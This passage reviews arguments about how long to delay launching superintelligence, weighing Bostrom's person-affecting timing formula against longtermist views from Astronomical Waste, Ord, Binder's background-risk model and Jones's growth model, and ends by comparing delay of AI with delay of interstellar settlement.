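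Bostrom argues that if we give extra weight to the worst-off, we should launch earlier than is best for the average person, because old, sick and poor people gain most from an early launch. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in remaining years but doesn't close it. However, this is at least as strong an argument for early treatment as for an early launch, since a cheap anti-ageing drug would help the same people without risking everyone's lives.

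Häggström objects that the models mostly measure well-being and ignore what people prefer. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. If he is right, the models can recommend a gamble that most of the people whose lives are at stake would refuse.

### Counting future people

The formula gives a much longer wait for anyone who cares even moderately about humanity's future. In the original case, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year and today's life expectancy, a person who would give up a tenth of their expected life for future generations would wait almost 11 years instead of eight months. The risk of extinction at launch would then fall from 18.6% to about 6.4%.

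On the impersonal view, future generations matter far more than that. Bostrom argued in a 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*, that a civilisation which spread to other galaxies could support an enormous number of people. Even if they were all biological humans, we would lose more than ten trillion potential lives in our local supercluster of galaxies alone for each second of delay. Bostrom still concludes that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1% of a billion years is ten million years.

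Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, measures the loss from delay more directly. The universe is expanding, so some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year, a loss he puts at about one part in five billion. At that rate, waiting a century loses one part in 50 million, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by just 0.000002 percentage points.

In his 2003 essay, Bostrom already discussed the special case of people who count only the interests of those now alive. He said that they should care about speed as well as safety, because someone alive today might survive to enjoy the long future only if technology advances quickly. The 2026 paper develops this position, though the essay gave much more attention to the impersonal view.

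Some people disagree that the far future should decide the matter. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to treating AI as a special case that ordinary policy analysis can't handle. The argument from future lives is also weaker if a superintelligence that killed humanity would settle the galaxies and have worthwhile experiences itself. Nobody knows whether it would, and many people would consider human extinction a terrible loss even if it did.

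Even on the impersonal view, it isn't worth waiting forever, because something else might destroy humanity first. Bostrom cites a minimal model by Binder (2021) that compares this background risk with the risk of the launch. If h is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, waiting is worthwhile only until the launch risk falls to h/(h + r). This is the earlier target with h in place of m₀ and zero in place of m₁, since only humanity's survival now counts.

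If the background risk is 0.1% a year, and the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 29 years. Humanity would then have a 96% chance of surviving both risks, compared with 80% if it launched immediately. If the background risk is 0.5% a year, the best wait would be 14 years. Bostrom expects the background risk to grow, which would shorten the best wait, but better defences against engineered pathogens would lengthen it.

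The 29 years are close to the 24 years that the timing formula gives for people with 400 years left to live. This is partly a coincidence of the numbers, but there is also a general reason for it. Those who consider only the interests of people alive today want to hurry because people will die during the wait. If human-level AI greatly reduced those deaths, they would have much less reason to disagree about how long to wait with those who care mainly about humanity's survival.

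The results of economic models also depend on how AI affects death rates. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones (2024) considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but adds a constant risk of extinction each year. The best length of time depends strongly on how quickly people stop benefiting from extra wealth, because more growth isn't worth much danger to people who already have most of what they want. The planner accepts far more total risk if the AI also lowers death rates. If human-level AI can lower them first, this becomes a much weaker reason to accept the danger of superintelligence.

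### Why starships can wait

If people kept ageing during a 24-year wait, about 1.5 billion would die at the present death rate. Delaying interstellar travel by the same 24 years would cause no deaths, but it would put about one part in 200 million of the reachable universe out of reach.

If the launch were delayed, some people alive today would lose their chance to travel to another star. That would be a loss to them, but ending ageing would do more to prevent it than launching earlier, because most of them would outlive even a century's delay if they stopped ageing.

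Delay could still matter if a colony around another star would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, a 24-year delay would add a risk of about 2.4%. But the first settlers would take decades to arrive and probably far longer to manage without supplies from home, so the colony would offer no protection for a long time. It also wouldn't be a reliable refuge from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow in faster ships.
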